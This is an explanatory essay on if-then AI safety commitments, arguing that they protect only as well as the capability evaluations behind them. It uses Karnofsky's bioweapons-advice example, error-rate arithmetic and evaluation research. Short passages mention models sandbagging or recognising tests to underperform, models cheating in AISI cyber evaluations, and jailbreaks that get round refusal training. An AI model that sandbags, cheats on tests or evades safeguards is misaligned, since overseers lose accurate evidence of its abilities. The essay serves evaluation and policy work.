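# Why if-then safety commitments depend on the quality of capability evaluations

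## How if-then commitments work and what they ask of a test

An if-then commitment is a promise about an AI model that may not exist yet. A developer names a dangerous capability in advance and promises to have stated safeguards in place if one of its models turns out to have that capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer will delay the model's release or even its development. Regulators can impose the same rule. Companies began to publish such commitments in 2023, and parts of the idea have since entered the law in California, New York and the European Union.

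A commitment has four parts. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which existing precautions stop being enough. A test, or more often a set of tests, is meant to establish whether a model has reached that level. The safeguards usually restrict what users can get out of the model and protect its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. The response is what the developer does if the model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. A developer can settle the threshold, the safeguards and the response years ahead, but no one can run the test until the model exists. The rest of the commitment does not take effect until someone has run the test and judged the result.

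Holden Karnofsky (2024) coined the term in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* and worked through one commitment in detail. In 2023, he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to define such policies and make the public case for them. He disclosed in the paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned. He joined Anthropic himself in January 2025.

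According to Karnofsky, if-then commitments are attractive partly because people who disagree about AI risk can accept the same commitment. People who expect dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards to follow soon, while those who expect such models late or never will expect to do little beyond some testing. This compromise assumes that both groups would believe the test.

### The worked example: advice on weapons

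Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and even fewer also want to make them. Such a model would provide that expertise to anyone who can use the model.

The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to give a malicious actor interactive advice that leaves them with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes describe an actor who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. A "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. He doesn't specify the scale of catastrophe, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference.

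If a model reaches the threshold, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined actor from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions address known weaknesses in training models to refuse dangerous requests. Users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training altogether. A model that resists every jailbreak is therefore still dangerous once someone steals it or the developer publishes the weights, as some companies do. A developer that cannot meet the conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky thinks that in practice this probably means pausing further development when warning signs appear.

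The threshold is very demanding to test. It involves a kind of person, a budget, a period of months, a probability of success and a scale of harm, and biology exam questions don't measure any of these.

### From the ideal experiment to the question set

To explain how evaluators could find out, Karnofsky starts with the experiment that would answer the question directly, then moves to less direct tests that they could realistically run.

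In the ideal experiment, researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant background, give them basic equipment, public reference material and the model, and ask them to produce and release a particular weapon. A control group would attempt the same without the model. The researchers would check whether the first group succeeded reasonably often and whether it did so more often than the control group. Nobody can run this experiment, most obviously because it involves making and releasing a weapon.

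In an approximation, participants do laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons production, but with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. These studies are still expensive and take a long time.

Evaluators can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, letting some participants consult the expert over chat while others work without that help. The experiment shows which steps novices fail at and where advice helps them most, though it doesn't test an AI model. Evaluators can then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. For example, they might show a model a participant's photograph of work in progress and ask what has gone wrong. The study could also weaken the case for the threat scenario, because if novices fail even with a real expert's help, a model that imitates the expert is less of a worry.

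In the simplest tests, at the bottom of the ladder, a model answers questions about chemistry or biology, or helps a person answer them. Most evaluations were like this when Karnofsky wrote. Each step down the ladder makes a test cheaper and faster to run, but less like the danger being tested for.

The simple tests rely on an inference about difficulty, so their scores are not small-scale versions of the ideal experiment's results. Talking a novice through the production of a weapon requires, among much else, a good command of the underlying science. If a model answers questions about that science worse than a person who has a search engine and no advanced model, it is unlikely to be a competent adviser. More generally, if dangerous ability D requires easier ability E, a model without E also lacks D, but a model with E may or may not have D. A test of E is therefore a rule-out test, in which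 failure is evidence that the model is safe in this respect.

Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models, which Karnofsky quotes at length, shows a developer using tests in this way. After talking to experts, the company concluded that it could not define strict thresholds with high confidence. It instead set relatively low thresholds, so that a model that reached them would trigger discussion with experts and a review of transcripts. Anthropic reported that the models had not met these thresholds, which were its most conservative for biological risk.

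Developers preferred tests like this because they are cheap, quick and safe to run, and can be repeated on every new model. They were also sufficient while models were weak, since a model that fails the easy task doesn't need a laboratory trial. As models improve and begin to pass, these tests are no longer enough, and the developer has to either run slower, more expensive tests or act as though the model had reached the threshold.

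### Elicitation

Evaluators also need to try to get a model's best performance before they infer from a failed test that it lacks a capability. A model that does badly may do well with a different prompt, with access to tools, or after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. Finding the model's best performance by such means is called elicitation. The score alone doesn't distinguish a model that cannot do the task from one that nobody prompted properly.

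In the Claude 3 results, for example, the new Opus model scored below its predecessor, Claude 2.1, on some experimental tests of biological design. Anthropic took this as a sign that its testers might not have drawn out the model's full ability. An unexpectedly low score from a newer model gives testers a reason to check for this problem, but a low score that everyone expects does not.

By 2024, as Karnofsky records, the leading developers had all made promises about how they would elicit their models' capabilities in tests. OpenAI promised to test versions of its models without safeguards that it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It would repeat the tests at least whenever effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. Google DeepMind said it was working to equip its evaluators with state-of-the-art elicitation techniques. Anthropic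 promised close to its best effort at elicitation, because someone who stole the model's weights could try just as hard. It also conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

The most explicit standard now comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers. Companies that sign must at least match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose (sandbagging).

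Tests can also overstate what a model can do. A model may score well because it memorised similar questions during training, so designers try to keep test material off the public web. Because a result describes the model only as testers found it that day, several developers leave a safety margin and act somewhat below the threshold.

### From one company's policy to law

The form took shape in September 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on the 19th, and a week later METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, having consulted with several parties on it beforehand. METR listed five components:

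- limits: which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe
- protections: which precautions the developer needs in order to contain the risk up to that point
- evaluation: how the developer will promptly catch early warning signs
- response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections cannot catch up
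- accountability: how outsiders can check that the developer keeps its word, and how it may change the policy

METR presented these policies as a first step companies could take before regulation, not as a replacement for it. It claimed that such policies would halt development at the right moments, provided the evaluations were accurate enough.

In Anthropic's version the thresholds were AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that a model at level 2 shows early signs of dangerous capability, such as instructions for bioweapons that are too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine returns. Anthropic placed its own 2023 models at this level. A model at level 3 substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or shows low-level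 autonomy. Anthropic left level 4 undefined. It promised to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level it had reached. Because the misuse thresholds compare the model with existing sources such as search engines, testers have to measure how much the model adds to those sources, which they cannot do by scoring the model alone.

OpenAI followed with a "beta" Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks differed in how closely they linked the "then" to the "if". Google DeepMind's first version described thresholds and a range of safeguards but, as Karnofsky points out, left the company to decide case by case which safeguards went with which threshold.

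At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind. They promised to set thresholds of intolerable risk, to assess whether a model had breached them or was getting close, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a policy. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development, but only seven included a commitment to full elicitation. Magic and xAI set thresholds without this commitment, so they rely on tests without promising how hard the testers will try. METR's count includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in 2026 with one that loosens the link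 between test results and consequences.

As of late November 2026, three bodies of law call for written frameworks, but they differ in status. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to check.

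New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must cover risk assessments, deployment decisions and third-party evaluation, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time and also requires independent audits. No federal statute overrides these state laws yet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), although a bill before Congress would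 limit what states may require.

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety chapter is closer to a true if-then commitment than California's statute. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, notify the EU's AI Office of their framework, and proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable.

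Both California and the European code leave developers to define their own thresholds and assess their own models against them, although the code also provides for outside evaluators. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, objected to this reliance on self-declaration. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including evaluation results.

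## The argument that a commitment fails where its test fails

In 2023, METR argued that responsible scaling policies would halt development at the right moments and so appeal to both sides of the argument about AI risk. It attached one condition, in parentheses: "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

The same page lists poor evaluations among the possible downsides of such policies. Tests have to detect early warnings of serious risks reliably without constantly raising false alarms, and METR wasn't sure anyone could build tests that do both. It described the science of these evaluations as "very new". Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, soon called for a proper science of evaluations.

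The policies would lose the support of people who fear dangerous models if the tests missed those models, and of people who think the danger is remote if the policies kept stopping harmless ones.

Written out in steps, the argument from bad tests to failed commitments goes like this:

1. An if-then commitment requires extra safeguards only for a model that has reached the capability threshold.
2. A developer cannot directly observe whether a model has reached the threshold, so it acts on the results of its capability evaluations.
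3. Those evaluations sometimes miss, meaning that they place a model below a threshold it has in fact reached.
4. After a miss, the developer leaves the extra safeguards off, and nothing else makes up for their absence.

Therefore, the commitment fails to protect anyone wherever its test misses, even if the developer follows it faithfully.

The wording of real policies shows the gap between the first two premises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, describes itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. That promise is about what a model can do, but Anthropic could act only on its beliefs about that. A company in this position can follow all its written procedures and still break its promise without knowing.

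Developers have other sources of information, such as reports from users, but most arrive after release. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, of METR, described capability evaluations as the most "load-bearing" evidence for the safety of models at the time. She thought tests of a model's alignment, or of the controls around it, might later take over this role.

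Few people dispute the third premise. Even Karnofsky writes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability. The fourth premise is the weakest, because a developer may have other evidence or safeguards to rely on.

The argument applies to binding commitments as well as voluntary ones. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, many would let evaluation results determine whether a developer may continue to develop or deploy a model. Such a treaty would also fail where its tests fail, and more countries would be relying on the same tests.

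### How an error gets from the test to the safeguard

Several steps connect a model's real capability to the safeguards around it. Evaluators choose tasks to stand in for the dangerous activity. The model attempts them and gets a score. Someone judges what the score means, and the developer then applies the safeguards or doesn't. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out the early steps for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. To build this one, the developer starts with the easiest ways a model could help an attacker, turns each into specific tasks, and measures the model on them. The developer must also explain why failure on the tasks is good enough evidence that the model can't help with real attacks.

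Evaluators may measure the wrong thing. If a model could coach a novice through laboratory work without doing well on written biology questions, for example, a low score on those questions would not rule out that ability. A test does not necessarily measure an activity just because the two share a label. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an example from law in which vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that testers can also miss a danger by examining parts separately when the harmful behaviour comes from their combination.

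This problem comes before any question about how carefully evaluators score the answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about regulation, arguing that if no existing benchmark measures what a law covers, whether graders agree on the scores is secondary.

Even with the right tasks, weak elicitation can produce a score that is too low. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), an argument from inability assumes that the model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. It also assumes that the model will remain unable to do the tasks during deployment, as it learns or as people modify it. A test result that was correct at the time can therefore understate the model's abilities later.

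Chance also affects test results, because evaluators have a limited number of tasks. Suppose a developer applies safeguards if a model succeeds on at least half of the test tasks. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent should trigger them. With ten tasks, however, it will succeed on four or fewer about one time in six, and the developer will leave the safeguards off. With a hundred tasks, the same error happens less than 2 percent of the time. Comparisons with people add noise, especially if few people take part. In its review of one safety case, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists noisy human baselines as an open problem and notes that the comparison inverts on two of five tasks.

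A test can also come too late. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* disclosed that the company had completed one set of evaluations three days behind schedule. Three days may well not matter, but a longer delay could leave a dangerous model in use without the safeguards it needs.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of missed and late detections. They place dangers on a single scale and assume that each level has its own detection rate, which depends on how well evaluators test for it. Evaluators see only the highest level that a test has detected, so their estimate is a lower bound on what the AI system can do. The chance of missing a threshold crossing altogether is

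e^(−A),

where A is the detection rate added up over all the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. Good testing just above the threshold makes A large and the chance of a miss small.

The numbers are illustrative. On a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, a modest set of tests that works equally well at every level misses the crossing just under 10 percent of the time. If testing is thin above level 6, the same tests miss it 40 percent of the time. If the threshold itself lies in the range where testing is thin, the chance of a miss is above 80 percent, even for a set of tests that is four times as sensitive at the lower levels. This is worrying for developers whose tests are mostly easy, since easy tests cluster at the low end of the scale.

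Even an accurate score can lead to the wrong decision if someone misreads it. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score never measures capability directly, because reading it that way already assumes a theory of what capability is. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique from June 2025, says that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even though models often appear to do well on the biology and cyber tests. A company also has a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation if the alternative would force it to delay a launch.

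At the last step, a developer may understand an accurate result but override it because of other priorities. The commitment fails in this case too, but a better test would not have helped.

Flawed tests also cause false alarms. A model that memorised the answers, or got lucky on ten tasks, may end up with safeguards it doesn't need.

Small doubts about each step of an argument add up to a larger doubt about its conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated this effect for part of an argument that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components. If the components are independent and the argument needs all of them, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubted that developers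 could reach such confidence, especially where a component involves a judgement about the future.

Reynolds adds that even well-supported steps in an argument may not connect. One team may show that a model without tools can't do a task, while another shows that customers use the finished product safely. If the product gives the model tools, neither study shows that the model with tools can't do the task. Multiplying the confidence in the two studies would be a mistake, because they don't form a connected argument.

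### How much a reassuring result is worth

The value of a reassuring result also depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before anyone tested it. Let *p* be that prior chance. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of dangerous models that the test passes as safe, and let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless models that it flags as dangerous. The chance that a model which passed as safe is in fact dangerous is

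pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The fraction divides the number of dangerous models that passed by the number of all models that passed. Doctors use the same arithmetic for medical tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for the negative predictive value, the proportion of people with a negative result who don't have the disease. The chance above is one minus that value.

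The numbers in this table are invented. They show what happens to 1,000 models when the false-alarm rate is 10 percent.

| Prior chance of danger (*p*) | Miss rate (*m*) | Dangerous models passed | Harmless models passed | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 6 | 882 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 30% | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| 60% | 30% | 180 | 360 | 33% |
| 60% | 5% | 30 | 360 | 7.7% |

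The test is identical in the first three rows. It gives good assurance when dangerous models are rare, and poor assurance when more than half are dangerous. To reduce the risk at *p* = 60 percent to its level at *p* = 20 percent, evaluators have to cut the miss rate from 30 percent to 5 percent. Since the prior chance rises as models become more capable, a developer has to keep improving its test as its models approach the threshold just to maintain the same assurance.

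By contrast, the share of alarms that are false falls as the prior chance of danger rises. At a prior chance of 2 percent, this test correctly flags 14 dangerous models and wrongly flags 98 harmless ones, so seven out of eight alarms are false. At 60 percent, fewer than one in ten are. Evaluators may get used to false alarms early on and keep ignoring alarms after they have become believable. Bova and colleagues list a similar barrier to effective testing, in which a team dismisses the first warnings as false positives and then puts its effort into justifying the dismissal. They say this is common when a deadline is close.

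A developer can reduce misses by flagging models at a lower score, but this produces more false alarms. Monaghan and colleagues show how large this trade-off can be with a screening measure for prostate cancer. At one cut-off, it caught 98 percent of the men with significant cancer and correctly cleared 16 percent of those without it. A lower cut-off caught 99.6 percent but cleared only 3 percent. A higher one cleared 57 percent but caught only 72 percent. Evaluators need a better test to reduce both kinds of error at once.

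Doctors know these rates because they can compare the screening result with a biopsy. Evaluators of AI models mostly have no equivalent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves this type of check out of its review of evaluations, on the grounds that there are no established gold-standard measures for what the tests are meant to measure. For weapons advice, the gold standard would be the experiment that nobody can run. A developer therefore can't use the formula to work out how risky its model is, though the formula does show which unknown quantities the answer depends on.

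It also simplifies by treating the miss rate as fixed. A model far above the threshold should be easier to catch than one that has only just crossed it, as in the model by Bova and colleagues. But a model that can recognise a test and underperform on purpose may become harder to catch as it gets more capable. Assurance could decline more slowly or more quickly than the table suggests, depending on which effect is larger.

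### Policies that need no capability test

If capability tests are this fragile, a developer or regulator might prefer a rule that doesn't use them. The simplest such rule is to put strong safeguards on every model, so that a model would be protected even if a test missed a dangerous capability. But developers would then have to put difficult and expensive safeguards on harmless models, which if-then commitments are meant to avoid. The rule would be especially hard on developers who publish their models' weights, because requiring secure weights for every model would end open release.

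Both policies protect the models that a test flags, so they differ only in how they treat models that pass. Suppose that safeguards work perfectly and cost S per model. Let H be the expected harm from a dangerous model without safeguards, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it, and let *r* be the chance given by the formula above. Protecting a model that passed costs S and prevents an expected harm of *r* × H. Relying on the test makes sense only if *r* × H is smaller than S.

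At 7.7 percent, the harm must therefore be less than 13 times the cost of the safeguards, and at 33 percent, less than three times. Two people can thus agree about how accurate a test is but disagree about whether it is accurate enough, because they disagree about H. Karnofsky concedes that the if-then framework probably can't be conservative enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

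Another option is to trigger safeguards by the amount of computation used in training. New York's law already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to help decide which developers it covers. Computation is easier to measure than capability because developers can estimate it before training and don't need to get the model's best performance out of it. But it is only a rough indicator of danger. As algorithms improve, a training run below the threshold can produce the same dangerous ability, while a run above it may produce a model that is harmless in the relevant respect. Using effective compute would correct for better algorithms, but someone would have to estimate how much better they are.

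An unconditional halt to development can begin without any test. Unless the halt is permanent, ending it requires some finding, which would probably involve tests of models or of the protections around them. A halt also stops harmless and useful models, so people who doubt the danger find it unacceptable. METR did not claim that conditional pauses were better in principle. In October 2023, it edited its page after readers worried that the page would seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if one could be achieved globally and reliably. METR added that views within the organisation varied.

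Unlike these alternatives, an if-then commitment can treat dangerous and harmless models differently. That makes it less burdensome than protecting or stopping everything, and it lets people with different expectations agree on one rule. This advantage depends entirely on the test. If a test passes dangerous and harmless models equally often, the formula returns *p*, the chance the developer started with, and the developer would be assigning safeguards at random.

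### Errors that do no damage

Many errors in a test can't change the decision that depends on it, so not every weakness in a test weakens the commitment. If a developer applies safeguards at a score of 80 percent, the decision is the same whether a model scores the 25 percent it is capable of or only 10 percent because of weak elicitation.

An evaluation error is also harmless if the safeguards it would have triggered are already in place. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes between showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Once a developer applies the required safeguards on that assumption, failing to detect the capability at that threshold does no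 further harm. The developer then depends on the safeguards working, and a missed capability at the next, higher threshold can still cause harm.

Other evidence can also reveal a danger that a test missed. Suppose a developer uses two independent tests, each with the earlier invented error rates, and treats a model as safe only if it passes both. If the prior chance that a model is dangerous is 60 percent, the chance that a passed model is dangerous falls from 33 percent to 14 percent, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10 percent to 19 percent.

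The improvement depends on the tests being independent, and they often aren't. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reviews a safety case in which two claims rest on the same method of testing with stand-in tasks. If that method misses a capability, both claims are wrong. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different lines of argument for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach, but two versions of one test would not count as different lines of argument.

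Safeguards other than tests can limit the damage even when every test misses a dangerous ability. The same safety case relies heavily on controls over the model, as well as on evidence that the model lacks certain abilities. Many of the doubts about its tests would be fatal if the case relied on that evidence alone, but the controls make them less serious. Evidence from use may also help if the developer can still act on it. A developer can add restrictions to a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights it has published.

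Errors towards caution usually waste money and time but don't directly reduce safety. For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. Such errors can still reduce safety indirectly, because people stop believing a test that constantly raises false alarms, and careful developers may fall behind careless ones. METR was worried enough about careful developers falling behind to suggest that policies include an exception for that situation, under which a developer would have to state openly that continuing was no longer safe.

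A missed capability causes a commitment to fail only when detecting it would have changed the decision and no other evidence or safeguard makes up for the miss. This may be true of a small fraction of misses for a weak model with several layers of protection, but it could be true of nearly all misses for a model close to the threshold whose developer relies on one kind of test.

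## The case for a science of evaluations

If a commitment fails wherever its test fails, the most direct remedy is a better test. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, made this case in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (January 2024). Apollo pointed out that responsible scaling policies already relied on evaluations, or "evals", and that future laws might tie a risk threshold to a specific test. A result that stops a launch could cost a company a lot of money, and the company might fight the decision in court. Its lawyers would presumably ask why the evaluators chose those questions and whether another team would have reached the same verdict. Apollo thought that existing evaluations could not withstand such scrutiny. It stood to gain from the research funding it asked for, but it was also admitting weaknesses in its own field.

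Its main evidence was that scores can depend heavily on details unrelated to the ability being tested. Apollo cited Sclar and colleagues (2023), who gave several open-source models prompts containing a few worked examples and found that subtle formatting changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported a smaller effect, about 5 points, from changes such as labelling the answer options (1) instead of (A) or adding an extra space before each answer.

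The 76-point difference is the largest that Sclar and colleagues found, in models that are now years old, and they were not testing for dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't mean that a threshold test could be wrong by that much. But even a 5-point difference would matter for a model close to the score at which a developer acts. If that score is 80 percent, and a model gets 78 with one prompt layout and 83 with another, then the choice of layout determines whether the model gets extra safeguards.

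Apollo's other example is about finding a model's best performance. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 and set a record on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, by combining several attempts at each question in a new way. When both models instead took a majority vote over 32 attempts, GPT-4 was still ahead. Days later, Microsoft published a prompting method that put GPT-4 narrowly above Gemini's record. Only the prompting method had changed, so anyone who had taken GPT-4's earlier score as its limit would have underestimated the model.

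Apollo summarised the research agenda as two questions: are evaluators measuring the right quantity, and how far can they trust the result? These are separate questions because a test may give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. Apollo's example is a test for violent language that detects only the most obvious violence.

### A specification for a threshold test

Apollo presented its essay as a call for action rather than a full solution, but the essay lists questions that a mature field should be able to answer about any evaluation. For a test that triggers safeguards, those questions amount to five requirements. The examples in the table are invented and based on Karnofsky's case of a model that advises novices on biological weapons.

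| Requirement | What evaluators state before the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The ability that the score stands for, what the test leaves out, and which scores count for or against the threshold | Finding faults in a novice's laboratory work; obtaining materials is outside the test; scoring below a novice with a search engine counts as evidence of inability |
| Coverage | The steps, wordings, languages and tools that the tasks include | Every step at which novices failed in earlier studies, with ten wordings of each task |
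| Replication | Model version, method of elicitation, computing budget and grading rules | Two teams work separately and reach the same verdict |
| Error rates | How often the test would pass a dangerous model or flag a harmless one | No more than 5 percent of dangerous models pass |
| Prediction | The score that evaluators expect from the next model | A forecast made before training ends, accurate to within 10 points |

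Evaluators need to specify more than the subject a test covers. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance on a test from the underlying capability, using mazes as an example. A score of 80 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the mazes were. The size of the largest maze the system reliably solves measures its capability, and it should stay the same if someone adds fifty easy mazes to the test. The threshold in an if-then commitment is about capability rather than test performance, so evaluators need to know how difficult their tasks are and what makes them difficult.

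Evaluators cannot test every version of a task. A task that can vary in ten ways, with three settings for each, has 59,049 versions. Burden notes that the number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks vary. Evaluators therefore have to choose which versions to test, and for a threshold test they should base that choice on how the harm would occur.

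The goals of replication and elicitation conflict. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Apollo Research recommended averaging results over several prompts with the same meaning. An average estimates how a model usually performs well. But someone who wants to misuse a model will keep whichever prompt works, so the best result matters more when judging whether the model has crossed a threshold.

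Taking the best result from many prompts tends to overstate a model's ability, because some of that result will be luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50 percent with each of 20 prompts, and the results vary independently. On a test of 100 tasks, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 59 percent on average. Evaluators can remove this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. A second team should then repeat both the prompt search and the final run.

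Apollo also wanted evaluators to state how much effort they had put into the search, perhaps as the amount of computation needed to bring out a behaviour. A commenter on *We need a science of evals*, the essay's version on the forum LessWrong, suggested that evaluators could report how much computation a model had withstood from the best known attack. The commenter conceded that an undiscovered attack might need far less.

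The requirement for error rates is the most demanding. Apollo hoped for guarantees such as "the bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use". Evaluators would need about 30,000 independent trials without a bad outcome to support that claim with 95 percent confidence by simple sampling, since 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. The trials would also have to resemble normal use, and running more of them doesn't show that they do.

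A miss rate is even harder to establish, because evaluators have no gold standard to compare their results with. The best available substitute may be to check a quick test against a slower, more realistic one, such as a laboratory trial.

Prediction is easier to check. Burden argues that anyone who declares a system fit for use is already predicting how it will behave outside the test. Evaluators can write down the score they expect from the next model and find out within months whether they were right, without anyone trying to make a weapon. If their forecasts keep failing, they don't understand what drives the score. Accurate forecasts are weaker evidence, since evaluators could learn to predict scores on a test that has little to do with the danger.

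### From the call to working tools

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) gives the same reason for better tests and adds that some of the necessary tests did not exist. The EU's AI Act referred to "high impact capabilities" that nobody had yet specified, and Anthropic was still defining the thresholds that would require its level 4 safeguards. People in the field told Apollo that existing tests were only spot checks, though Apollo based this on conversations rather than systematic interviews.

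Apollo asked for money to build tests as well as run them, because running a test may be only a tenth of the total effort. A small research team can spend months building a good set of tests, and the result may still contain serious faults. Companies used SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, as an indicator of whether models could speed up AI research, but many of the problems turned out to be underspecified or impossible to solve. Skilled engineers had to check every problem by hand to produce a cleaner version.

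After testing OpenAI's o1-preview, Apollo also struggled to turn notable results into clear recommendations, partly because it lacked well-defined thresholds and partly because it might not have drawn out the model's full ability.

The British government was already funding research on these problems through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes a field with no consensus on methods or language, immature tools and haphazard data analysis. One AISI team stress-tests the methods behind the institute's own claims and also aims to comment independently on other organisations' measurements. AISI promised to develop statistical tools for small samples and methods for predicting a new model's capabilities before anyone tests it.

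AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists HiBayES, a statistical framework released the same month. Realistic tasks are slow and expensive, so a model may attempt only a few of them. Hierarchical statistical models like HiBayES can reduce the resulting uncertainty by using patterns across related tasks and AI models. In July 2025, the team published a method for checking the reliability of automated graders and a protocol for elicitation experiments. In the second half of 2026, AISI released optstop, which runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a task.

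Most of these tools help evaluators decide how far to trust a result. To decide what to measure, AISI has broken dangerous abilities into parts. Its test for self-replication, for example, has 50 tasks that are meant to cover the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. If the breakdown leaves out a route to self-replication, the test will too, and better statistics will not reveal the omission.

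In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can complete a task without the skill the task is supposed to measure, which would make it look more capable than it is. Other work from 2026 suggests that tests can also understate capability. Standard tests limit how much computation an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the limit changed both the agents' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A threshold score therefore means little unless the evaluators also state the computation limit.

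### Reporting standards and shared guidance

Outsiders can check a test against the specification only if the developer publishes enough about it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Medicine has similar checklists for clinical trials.

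STREAM asks developers to report which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how many questions the test had, how the testers elicited the model's performance, and how humans did on the same material. It also asks how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release, which directly addresses the commercial pressure. If an answer would help someone build a weapon, the developer can give it privately to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body instead. The checklist covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy all of it while describing a poor test.

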